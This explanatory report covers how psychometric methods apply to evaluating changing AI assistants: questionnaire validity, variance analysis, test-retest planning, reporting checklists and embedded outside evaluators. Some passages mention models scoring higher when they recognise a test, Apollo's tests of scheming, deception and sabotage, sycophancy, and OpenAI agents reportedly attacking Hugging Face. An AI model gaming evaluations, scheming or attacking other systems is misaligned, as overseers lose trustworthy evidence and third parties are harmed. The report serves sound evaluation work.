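- **Human constructs transfer.** A construct is the property that a test is meant to measure, such as extraversion. If it transfers, it is a useful way to describe how models behave.
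- **The statistical methods transfer.** Variance components, invariance tests and the rest would then give sound answers with data from AI systems.

Evidence against the questionnaires does not show whether the statistics transfer to AI systems. Researchers need those statistics to show that a questionnaire has failed. For example, models' answers to personality questionnaires lack the expected five-factor structure, but this counts against the questionnaires only if factor analysis is a fair test of those answers.

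### The questionnaires

Several of the researchers who looked for that structure in 2023 have since made a general case against using human tests on AI, in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026). They argue that psychologists build a questionnaire by choosing the items, estimating how each one relates to the trait, and checking the predictions, all on a defined population such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. A language model doesn't belong to that population, so although the questionnaire still produces a score, the model's answers may relate to the trait differently or not at all. The trait itself may not carry over either, because it summarises regularities in human lives.

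A human-looking score doesn't prove much either. In one reference sample, people's average scores on the Big Five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 on a five-point scale. If a questionnaire has equal numbers of forward-scored and reverse-scored items for each trait, a model that answers "strongly agree" to everything scores exactly 3 on every trait, which looks fairly ordinary.

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and compared the answers with the models' behaviour. The questionnaires were moderately reliable, but the answers matched the behaviour poorly. Their 2025 preprint, which covered 13 of the smaller open models, describes the tests in detail. For each questionnaire, the researchers chose a task that should reveal the same property. The models wrote reference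 letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users moving to a large US city, and gave advice on moral dilemmas.

When the researchers reworded the items, most models were about as consistent as the 150 people who answered both wordings. Replacing a colon with a question mark at the end of the prompt changed few answers. Reversing the order of the answer options changed far more, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire.

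Scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another much as they do in people. The correlation between sexism and racism scores, for example, was 0.53. But models that scored higher for sexism or racism tended to show less of that bias in the tasks. The researchers suggest that blunt questions about women or Black people trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not.

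The negative correlations are less certain than the failure to find positive ones. They rest on 12 models from four developers, with one task per property. With so few models, even a correlation of 0.53 has a 95% interval from about zero to 0.84. The racism result may also partly reflect differences in knowledge. Within a family, larger models scored lower on the questionnaire but treated the two groups of users more differently, possibly because a small model that doesn't know which neighbourhoods are prosperous can't steer white users towards them. Even so, anyone who wants to use a questionnaire in place of a behavioural test needs evidence that it predicts behaviour.

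### The constructs

A questionnaire adapted for AI systems might still measure the same human traits. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) adapted Big Five items for language models and gave them to 244 models. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores, and four of the five traits were nearly indistinguishable. The Big Five therefore seem poorly suited to describing how models differ, even with adapted items.

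Other constructs may do better, particularly when evaluators measure them through behaviour. Contreras's human raters and judge models, for example, agreed fairly well about which models were guarded, so guardedness can be a usable construct even though models' self-ratings of it were uninformative. Evaluators have to show that each construct is usable separately.

The strongest evidence that models have some kind of stable profile comes from Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*. They gave nine models seven questionnaires, totalling 157 items, five times in Chinese and five times in English. When given the answers from one repeat, a classifier trained on the other repeats identified the model 81% to 83% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Even the pattern of items a model failed to answer identified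 it at least 67% of the time.

That can still be consistent with the 3% that Zierahn and colleagues found, because a classifier can combine small differences across 157 items, and most of those differences disappear when a researcher averages the items into a few traits. Recognising a model doesn't show what its answers measure. A habit of choosing high numbers would help to identify a model just as well as a real disposition would. Shao and colleagues claim only to have found reproducible patterns of response, and they call for tests against behaviour.

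The researchers also ran all their repeats between 10 and 17 April 2026, so the repeats show that the profiles are stable for about a week. They tried a second prompt in late June, so any difference from the April results could come from the prompt or from the ten weeks in between.

### The statistical methods

*Machine Psychometrics*, by two researchers at the company Evolutionairy AI, proposes using psychology's measurement logic without reusing its questionnaires directly. Evaluators would define properties that suit AI systems, such as resistance to a user's pressure or accurate reporting of what a tool returned. They would publish a profile for each version of a system, with error margins and a statement of where the profile applies.

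One of the methods that *Machine Psychometrics* borrows is signal detection theory, which separates how well a system tells two kinds of case apart from how readily it acts. Suppose an assistant answers 84% of the questions it has enough information to answer, and makes up an answer to 16% of those it doesn't. After an update the figures are 93% and 31%. The invented answers have nearly doubled, but the assistant may be as good as before at telling the two kinds of question apart. Its sensitivity is

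d′ = z(share of answerable questions answered) − z(share of unanswerable questions answered),

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. That gives 0.99 + 0.99 ≈ 2.0 before the update and 1.48 + 0.50 ≈ 2.0 after it. Only the threshold for answering has moved. The calculation assumes that the system's evidence follows normal curves of equal width for both kinds of question, which may be wrong, but it needs no human questionnaire and no other AI systems.

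In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) apply variance components analysis to AI models. Ten open models rated over 100,000 words five times each on 14 scales, such as how exciting or moral each word is. The researchers split the variation in ratings into what the models agreed on, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, each model's reactions to particular words, and noise. Reactions to particular words made up 16.9% of the variance on average, while simulations without such reactions almost never gave an estimate above 0.03%. A model's unusual reactions on one scale were also easier to predict from its own reactions on the other scales than from other models' reactions.

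No person could rate that many words five times on 14 scales, so here the method works better on machines than on people. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these word ratings predict anything a user would notice. Their study also covered only ten models, which is too few to say much about other models.

So the statistical methods can transfer, but each makes assumptions about its data, and AI systems violate some of those assumptions more severely than people do.

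### Few systems, many of them related

Factor analysis, item calibration and reliability coefficients all describe variation across a population. Sühr and colleagues point out that many of the roughly 4,500 models on one leaderboard derive from very few pre-trained ones, so it is unclear what a representative sample would be. Jung and colleagues left out factor analysis and Cronbach's alpha for this reason.

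The loss of information from related models, noted earlier for Anand's systems, can be large. The 244 models that Zierahn and colleagues tested come from 49 families, or about five per family. If families are of equal size m and their members correlate at ρ, then for estimating an average, n models are worth

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5 the 244 models are worth about 82, and at 0.9 about 53.

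Running the same models more times doesn't help, because it doesn't add models to the sample. Contreras collected 258,097 responses from 25 models, and the factor analysis weighted them to count as 25. Refitting the analysis without one developer's models at a time is a better check. When Contreras did this, at least 90% of the items stayed with their original trait each time. But the verbosity trait depended heavily on OpenAI's four models. Without them, its similarity to the original was only 0.61, where 0.95 or more counts as equivalent.

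The population of AI systems also changes quickly, so items calibrated on last year's models may work differently with this year's. The best solution is to use a method that doesn't need a population, such as directly comparing two pinned versions of a company's assistant. Thousands of runs can't substitute for more systems, but they are useful for this kind of comparison. That many runs are affordable when each is a short question, but may not be when each is an agent task that takes hours.

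### Patterns between systems and within one system

Even a perfect sample of systems might reveal little about a single system. The psychologist Peter Molenaar raised this objection to his own field in *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004), using the concept of ergodicity from physics. *Statistics is not measurement* explains that group results apply to individual members only if variation between individuals has the same structure as variation within one individual over time. Roughly, every individual must follow the same statistical process, and that process must not change over time. An AI system that changes with each update does not meet the second condition.

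Suppose three assistants write answers that average 200, 300 and 400 words, and make 6, 4 and 2 errors per hundred answers. Across assistants, longer answers go with fewer errors, perhaps because larger models write more and have learned more facts. But within each assistant, every extra 100 words per answer adds one error per hundred answers, because longer answers contain more statements that could be wrong. If the company behind the middle assistant makes its answers 100 words longer, we would predict 2 errors per hundred answers from the comparison between assistants, but 5 from the pattern within that assistant.

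People show such differences too. *Person, Population, Mechanism* describes Fisher and colleagues' analysis of six samples. Fear and avoidance always went together across people, but the link varied much more within individuals, and a few people were more likely to approach a situation when they felt afraid.

For language models, the closest evidence comes from Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as turning over cards carefully in a gambling game, and then gave them the task in the same conversation. They varied the temperature, random seed and system prompt, which gave about 54 sets of conditions per model, and calculated the correlation between intention and behaviour separately within each model. Averaged over tasks, the correlation was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude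 3.7 Sonnet, so the overall average of 0.25 describes neither model. Because the study varied settings rather than dates, it shows that patterns differ between models, but not how one system's pattern changes over time.

A company should therefore be careful about borrowing results from a panel of systems, such as the number of traits or the share of variation that comes from response bias. *Measurement invariance within and between individuals* (Adolf, Schuurman and colleagues, 2014) treats whether a test works the same way at both levels as a separate problem, so passing an invariance test between systems doesn't settle that question.

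Molenaar's remedy was to take many measurements of each individual over time. This is hard with people. With an AI system, it is easy to run one version repeatedly, but those runs show only how much that version varies and don't show the effect of an update. An assistant that has had ten updates provides only eleven versions to compare, however often the team runs each one.

### What counts as the same system

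Researchers who follow people over time assume that they are testing the same person each time, even if that person has changed. But a company can replace an assistant's weights and keep its name, and the old model's dispositions need not carry over to the new one. It also isn't settled whether a model is one individual. Sühr and colleagues note that some researchers treat each model as a single respondent, while others treat it as a whole population because different prompts can make the same weights answer as many different characters.

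An evaluator can avoid much of this difficulty by stating what the repeated measurements track. A food inspector can track a restaurant through a change of chef without claiming that anyone's cooking has improved. A company can likewise track its product through every update and report that the product has become more cautious. To say that a particular disposition has grown, the company would need evidence that the same disposition persisted through the updates.

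Model names are a poor guide to how similarly two models behave. In the profiles from Shao and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were almost the same, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite were clearly different. The classifier, trained on English answers, could still recognise models from their Chinese answers up to 78% of the time, so a large part of a model's profile survived the change of language. A more direct test than comparing names would be to train a similar classifier on the May versions of several assistants and see whether it recognises the August versions.

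#### Memory and fresh conversations

Someone who takes a test twice may remember the first attempt, but a language model won't if the evaluator starts a new conversation each time. The evaluator can therefore present the same item with the options in both orders without the first answer affecting the second. Separate conversations are useful because, according to research cited in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), conversation history can shift models' personality scores.

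But behaviour in a fresh conversation may differ from behaviour in a long one. Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, with the same settings. For sycophancy, the tendency to go along with other people's opinions, the correlation between stated intention and behaviour fell from 0.47 to −0.07. For honesty, which they measured by how well a model's confidence held up, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. The models described themselves fairly consistently either way, but their sycophantic behaviour in one arrangement did not correlate with their sycophantic behaviour in the other (−0.02).

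The questionnaire had apparently influenced the behaviour it was supposed to predict. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore recommend separate conversations for safety tests, which is right if the aim is to remove the test's influence. But a fresh conversation may not predict what the assistant will do forty messages into a real one, so a team that cares about long conversations needs to test those too.

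Agents that keep a lasting memory are harder to test repeatedly. Erasing the memory before each test prevents earlier sessions from affecting the result, but the agent tested is then different from the one people use. A team that controls the memory can instead save a copy, start every run from that copy and discard whatever the run adds. It can also compare an agent with six months of memory against the same agent with none, which would separate the effect of memory from that of the weights. If the provider stores the memory and won't let the team copy or restore it, each test may change how the agent behaves in the next one.

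#### Archived versions

A team can rerun an earlier version of an AI assistant, whereas it can't retest a person as they were months ago. This makes up for much of what AI systems lack as test subjects. With open weights, the team can rerun a version for as long as it keeps the files and the software, but with closed models it can do so only until the provider retires the version or changes the software around it.

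### Tests that a system recognises

People often behave differently when they know someone is assessing them, an effect psychologists call reactivity. AI systems can also behave differently on a test, either because they saw its items in training or because they detect from its style that it is a test.

The classic questionnaires are especially vulnerable because, as *FATE-5* (2026) warns, their items may well be in models' training data. Ye and colleagues point out that a model could then repeat a familiar pattern of answers instead of showing its usual tendencies. Rewording the items offers some protection. Jung and colleagues wrote new versions that could not have been in any tested model's training data, and most models answered them much as they had answered the originals. So most answers did not depend on memorising the exact wording, although a model could still have learned what kind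 of answer such questions call for.

Recognition is a bigger problem for measuring change than for a single report. If a system always behaved better under test by the same amount, the excess would cancel when a team compared two versions. An update can change how often the system recognises a test, however. Suppose an assistant passes 95% of items when it recognises the test and 75% when it doesn't, and that an update raises the share of items it recognises from 10% to 30%. Its score rises from

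0.10 × 95 + 0.90 × 75 = 77%

to

0.30 × 95 + 0.70 × 75 = 81%.

Users would notice no improvement, because the assistant's pass rate in ordinary use is still 75%. The 4-point gain is as large as the drop that worried the evaluators of the invented assistant.

Fresh conversations don't stop a model from recognising test items, because the cue is in the item itself, and more runs only give a more precise estimate of the inflated score. Running an archived version alongside the new one makes the comparison fair in other respects but doesn't remove the difference in how well the two versions recognise the items. It would help more to write items that look like real requests, keep them private, and check whether behaviour in the test matches behaviour in logs of actual use. If the test score rises after an update but the logs show no change, recognition is one possible reason.

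Evaluators can reduce the effect of earlier training on test items in a way that would be absurd with people. Sühr and colleagues describe research in which every model gets extra training on the test task before the models are compared, so that earlier exposure matters less. This requires access to the weights or at least a fine-tuning service. It also suits tests of ability better than tests of caution, because training a model on a safety test may change the behaviour the team wants to measure.

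### Which methods suit one changing system

A company with a single assistant can use many of these methods without a panel of other systems. In the table, "one system" includes two versions of the same assistant.

| Method | Needs a population of systems? | Works on one system? | Assumes stability between occasions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error of a pass rate | No | Yes | No |
| Test-retest reliability | Only for a correlation across systems | Yes, as agreement item by item | Yes, of the property measured |
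| Statistical change detectors | No | Yes | No, but the prompts and settings must stay the same |
| Formula for the retesting interval | No | Yes | Yes, of the rate of drift |
| Variance components for comparing systems | Yes | No | Yes, apart from random differences between dates |
| Variance components with dates as the objects of measurement | No | Yes, with many dates | No, since differences between dates are the signal |
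| Regression for rater severity | No | Yes, with overlapping raters | Yes, of each rater's severity |
| Rescoring stored outputs with one judge | No | Yes | No |
| Matrix of traits and methods | Yes | Only with single answers as the units | No |
| Factor models and invariance tests | Yes | Only with single answers as the units | Yes, of at least some items |
| Balanced forward and reverse items | No | Yes | No, but bias must affect both kinds of item equally |
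| Signal detection theory | No | Yes | No, but the questions must be equally hard |
| Rasch scales and item banks | Yes, to calibrate the items | Yes, after calibration | Yes, of the anchor items' difficulty |

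## What an evaluation report should record

Almost every method that works on a single assistant requires records from the first evaluation. Evaluators can't rerun a version if the report omitted its identifier, or rescore answers that the team deleted.

### What published evaluations leave out

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) audited 40 studies that tested generative AI and appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each study was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one tested model family already had a public successor. Only seven studies gave a dated version identifier or something equally precise, and only three clearly repeated any of the evaluation on a successor.

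Iacono picked the studies for variety and coded them alone, so the counts don't show how common these gaps are. In *Frontier Lag*, a much larger audit, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found similar gaps. They identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Of those they could read in full, only 18.4% stated when the testing took place. Of the full-text articles on reasoning models, 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was switched on.

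The missing dates weaken the audit's main result. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that the median paper's models trailed the best model available at the time of testing by 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But most of the testing dates were also estimates, and in the 746 papers with a stated date and a rated model, the gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who record dates may also choose newer models, or the estimated dates may have been too late.

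An old result can still be valid if it is reported for a specific model and date. Iacono notes that "GPT-4o scored 68% in September 2024" stays true, while "language models score 68%" may not. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts make the second kind of claim, about "AI" in general.

### The reporting list

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how developers report tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, and Gringras and Salahshoor offer a 13-item checklist for academic papers. The list below is for a team that expects to compare its result with a later one. The entries come from an invented company that is about to release an assistant built on a pinned model version.

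| What to record | Entry for the invented assistant |
|---|---|
| System identity | Model identifier, full system prompt, tools, state of memory, any known filters |
| Settings | Temperature and reasoning effort as served to users, token limit, a new conversation for each item |
| Dates | First and last run (2 and 8 March) and date of publication |
| Runs | 800 items once each, 100 of them four more times |
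| Sources | Two judge models from different developers, two human reviewers, tool logs, an outside team |
| Independence of sources | Who chose and paid each one, and what it had seen of the others' results |
| Rater overlap | 50 answers that both reviewers marked |
| Anchors | Which items will stay unchanged, and who has seen them |
| Detectable change | 4 points on the full test, 10 on the monthly one, each with about 80% power |
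| Disagreements | On the same 200 answers, the judges passed 78% and the reviewers 71% |
| Events that would void the result | A new model, tool or memory feature; a serious incident; a failed monthly test |

The smallest change the evaluation could detect is the easiest entry to forget. If a later team reports no significant change, readers need to know whether its evaluation would have detected a 10-point decline.

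After an event voids a result, the result still accurately describes the old version but no longer supports claims about the current one. Fan and colleagues recommend reporting every score with the exact model version and test date, and retesting after a materially new release. They did not examine whether retesting after a fixed number of months would also work.

### Which claims an update reopens

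A release decision usually rests on a chain of claims. The invented company might reason that its assistant passes 78% of safety items, so it will properly handle most risky requests from real users. The company might also expect moderators to catch most of the assistant's mistakes, and conclude that serious incidents will be rare.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that evidence for each step in a chain of inferences does not necessarily support the whole chain. Two consecutive findings can be combined only if they match in object, population, conditions, outcome and period, or if separate evidence justifies inferring across the difference. Their assumptions must also be compatible, and the combined claim must include the uncertainty of both. In one of Reynolds's examples, companies cited the way they had built their legal research tools to advertise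 them as free of hallucinations, but a later evaluation measured hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

These five conditions can also help evaluators work out which links need new evidence after an update. A link needs it if the update changed something the two findings had in common.

| Event | What no longer matches | What the company should check again |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | Object | The pass rate and behaviour with users; also the moderators' success, if the new mistakes look different |
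| A new system prompt | Conditions, or the object if the claim is about the product | The pass rate with the new prompt, and behaviour with users |
| Many more teenage users | Population | Behaviour with users, and the incident rate |
| A stricter definition of "incident" | Outcome | The incident rate |
| Six months with no known change | Period | A short test before describing the old result as current |

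The study of the moderators is the hardest case. Iacono suggests that findings about people and workflows often last longer than scores, but warns that they still depend on the model. Suppose moderators caught 90% of the old assistant's mistakes because most were obvious. If the new version makes fewer mistakes but they sound more plausible, that figure may no longer hold. The company could check this without repeating the whole study by giving the moderators a sample of the new mistakes.

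Reynolds also warns that an average can hide detail needed to support a later claim. If the company keeps only the 78% average, it can't later work out how the assistant did on the kinds of request that teenagers make, so it should keep the result for every item.

### A plan for six months

The company writes 800 safety items, keeps them private, and fixes the following schedule before release.

| When | What it measures | Who scores it |
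|---|---|---|
| Before release, over seven days | All 800 items, with 100 of them repeated four times; 40 tasks with tools in a test environment, five runs each | Both judge models score every answer; two reviewers read 200 answers, 50 of them in common; a script counts unauthorised actions |
| Before release | 200 items that an outside team wrote and keeps secret | The outside team |
| Every day | Short prompts that detect a change in the underlying model | A script |
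| Months 1 to 5 | 160 of the 800 items, a different fifth each month; complaints per thousand conversations | Both judge models; support staff |
| Month 6, over seven days | All 800 items on the current assistant and on the release version; the tool tasks again | As before release, but the reviewers read 200 new answers mixed with 50 old ones, all undated |
| Month 6 | 200 unused items on both versions | The outside team |

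Each time it evaluates the assistant, the company archives the prompts, answers, tool logs, verdicts, grading instructions and version identifiers. It also keeps the release version's system prompt and settings, so it can rebuild the whole assistant as long as the provider offers the pinned model.

Each comparison uses the same items on both occasions. Suppose 16% of items change from pass to fail or from fail to pass, as when the invented assistant described earlier failed 20 of 200 items it had passed and passed 12 it had failed. The standard error of the change on n items is then about √(0.16/n), which is 1.4 percentage points for 800 items and 3.2 for 160. The full 800-item test has an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point change.

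The monthly test can detect only large declines, so the company decides in advance that a net loss of 12 or more of the 160 items will trigger a full reassessment. An unchanged assistant would trigger a reassessment in about one test in 100, or in roughly 6% of six-month plans. An assistant that had become 10 points worse would trigger one in about four tests out of five. The company can detect smaller losses by averaging the five months' results, because together the tests cover all 800 items and the average change has a standard error of 1.4 points.

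These figures don't include day-to-day variation, like that in Vasilyev's chatbot ratings. Spreading the two full tests over a week averages out some of it. The monthly spacing is only a starting guess, because the interval formula requires a rate of drift, and there is no estimate yet for a new assistant.

Three other events also trigger a full reassessment:

- The company plans to change the model, add a tool or add memory. It finishes the reassessment before users get the change.
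- The daily detector raises an alarm, the company runs the next 160 items at once, and the assistant fails the monthly rule.
- The assistant contributes to a serious incident of a kind that the test should have predicted.

The company should respond differently when the scorers change. If the reviewers mark the 50 old answers more leniently in month 6 than they did before release, the company should correct for that before concluding anything about the assistant. If a judge model has changed, the company rescores the stored answers.

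#### What the plan costs

The company collects 3,600 answers to its own items, and two judges give 7,200 verdicts. At an assumed five cents for each answer and each verdict, that comes to $540, plus the cost of the tool tasks. The reviewers make 550 readings, which take about 46 hours at five minutes each. The outside team will probably cost more than everything else together. If the company has to cut, it should cut monthly tests before it cuts the archive, because nobody can recreate lost answers from a retired version.

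Reuse also makes the items less reliable, because each test exposes them to the provider. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit by Balloccu and colleagues, which estimated that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to OpenAI's models within a year while testing those models. The invented company sends each item to its provider on only three occasions, though it repeats some items within an occasion. The outside team's unused items provide a rough check. If the current version beats the release version on the 800 old items but not on the 200 new ones, the old items may have leaked, or the current version may recognise them. This check would reliably detect only a large effect, of about 9 points or more.

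### Dates and versions in developers' reports

Most of the evidence in a system card comes from around the time of the model's release. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. The tests compared the model with recent OpenAI models and with pre-release checkpoints, which are versions saved during development. Such a comparison can show whether a tendency grew from one version to the next, but not how the released model behaves three months later. The outside assessors in the Mythos Preview welfare assessment were similarly limited, because they saw only versions from before training ended.

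Some cards usefully record a test that did not happen. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (miclchen) quotes the card for Claude Opus 4.6, which says that Apollo gave no formal assessment because developing the experiments would have taken too long. Without that sentence in the card, a reader might have assumed that the model had passed.

The evaluator METR records several of the items on the list. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gives the exact dates of the assessment (16 February to 16 March) and states whether redactions removed anything important to its conclusions. When METR revised its review of an Anthropic risk report, it kept both versions public and listed the differences (METR, 2026), so readers can see what changed in its judgement.

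Plans for repeat testing after release are less definite. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including after deployment. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI writes that attack testing may happen periodically or after changes to infrastructure or code. Neither statement commits OpenAI to repeating a test. A table like the invented company's would let outsiders check whether a planned test took place.

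### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, so evaluators will examine it and publish their evidence and conclusions. The company wants evaluators to have expertise and independence, and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists two further conditions, sufficient access and freedom to publish.

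NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff can use company hardware, office space and internal systems, but can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need approval before they publish.

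OpenAI's programme is more limited. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out their subjects:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
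- Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish findings.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six for four months. Under terms quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

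Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work starting in early December. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though an OpenAI Foundation board committee will get the full findings. Transluce will say publicly which requests OpenAI declined.

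In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes critics who say the programme falls well short of that. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

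#### Access and repeated measurement

To show whether a tendency has grown, evaluators need to repeat the same tasks on fixed dates, record which versions they tested, and score every run by the same standard. A team could spend a year inside a company without measuring the same thing twice. For example, it might investigate an incident in month one and study a new training run in month five. Both could be excellent work, but neither would show whether a tendency had grown.

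Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, using broader access. If the second assessment finds more problems, OpenAI's tests may have become worse, or Transluce may have seen more because of the broader access. Transluce could separate these explanations by repeating part of the December work with only the December access. It would also need to use released models for that part, because the ban on publishing results from internal models could leave gaps in the published series of results.

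OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is sensible for a dangerous flaw, but by publication the report may describe a system that OpenAI has already changed. Readers therefore need the test date, the version tested and the date of any fix.

#### Access and independence

OpenAI's four assessors work largely on different questions, so their findings are not four measurements of one property. Apollo and METR overlap most, since both will look at alignment and monitoring. Their agreement would be weaker evidence if both relied on the same logs from OpenAI, because both would be misled if a monitor missed an incident.

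METR's work on Anthropic's February risk report shows how much an outside review can depend on the developer's evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists evidence that includes a draft of an internal review, passages Anthropic had removed from the public report, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark each conclusion that rests on non-public evidence, so readers can distinguish its independent judgement from evidence that may not be independent.

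Payment and selection also affect an evaluator's independence. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, but says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Transluce takes no money for its pilot, only computing and workspace, but OpenAI still approves its staff.

Outside evaluators may also be short of time. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers investigated on site for six days in total. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. An outside team that relies on AI agents should record which models those agents run on, because an agent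 built on the model under investigation may share its blind spots.

Access still matters because an embedded team with saved checkpoints and old transcripts can run a fixed set of private tasks on every major version and score all the answers in one batch, which few outsiders could do. The agreement should give the team the right to keep using the same tasks and to publish each result with its date.

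### What the EU code requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable general-purpose models and uses both kinds of trigger from the invented company's plan. A signatory must update its risk assessment when it has reason to think the earlier justification no longer holds, for example after further training, new tools or a serious incident. If the change is deliberate, the signatory must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, though there are exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

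That exception relies on the developer knowing whether the model has changed. That assumption is reasonable for weights, which the developer controls, but less safe for behaviour in use, which can shift with a new filter or a new group of users. However, the code also lists material changes in use as a reason to update.

The code, as miclchen quotes it, also describes at least 20 business days (about 28 calendar days) as appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. OpenAI released four versions of chat-latest between May and August 2026, at intervals of 23, 27 and 43 days, so an outside team that spent 28 days on each would twice have finished after the next version was released. Such a team would do better to run the full evaluation on a pinned version and give each new release a short test on the same items.
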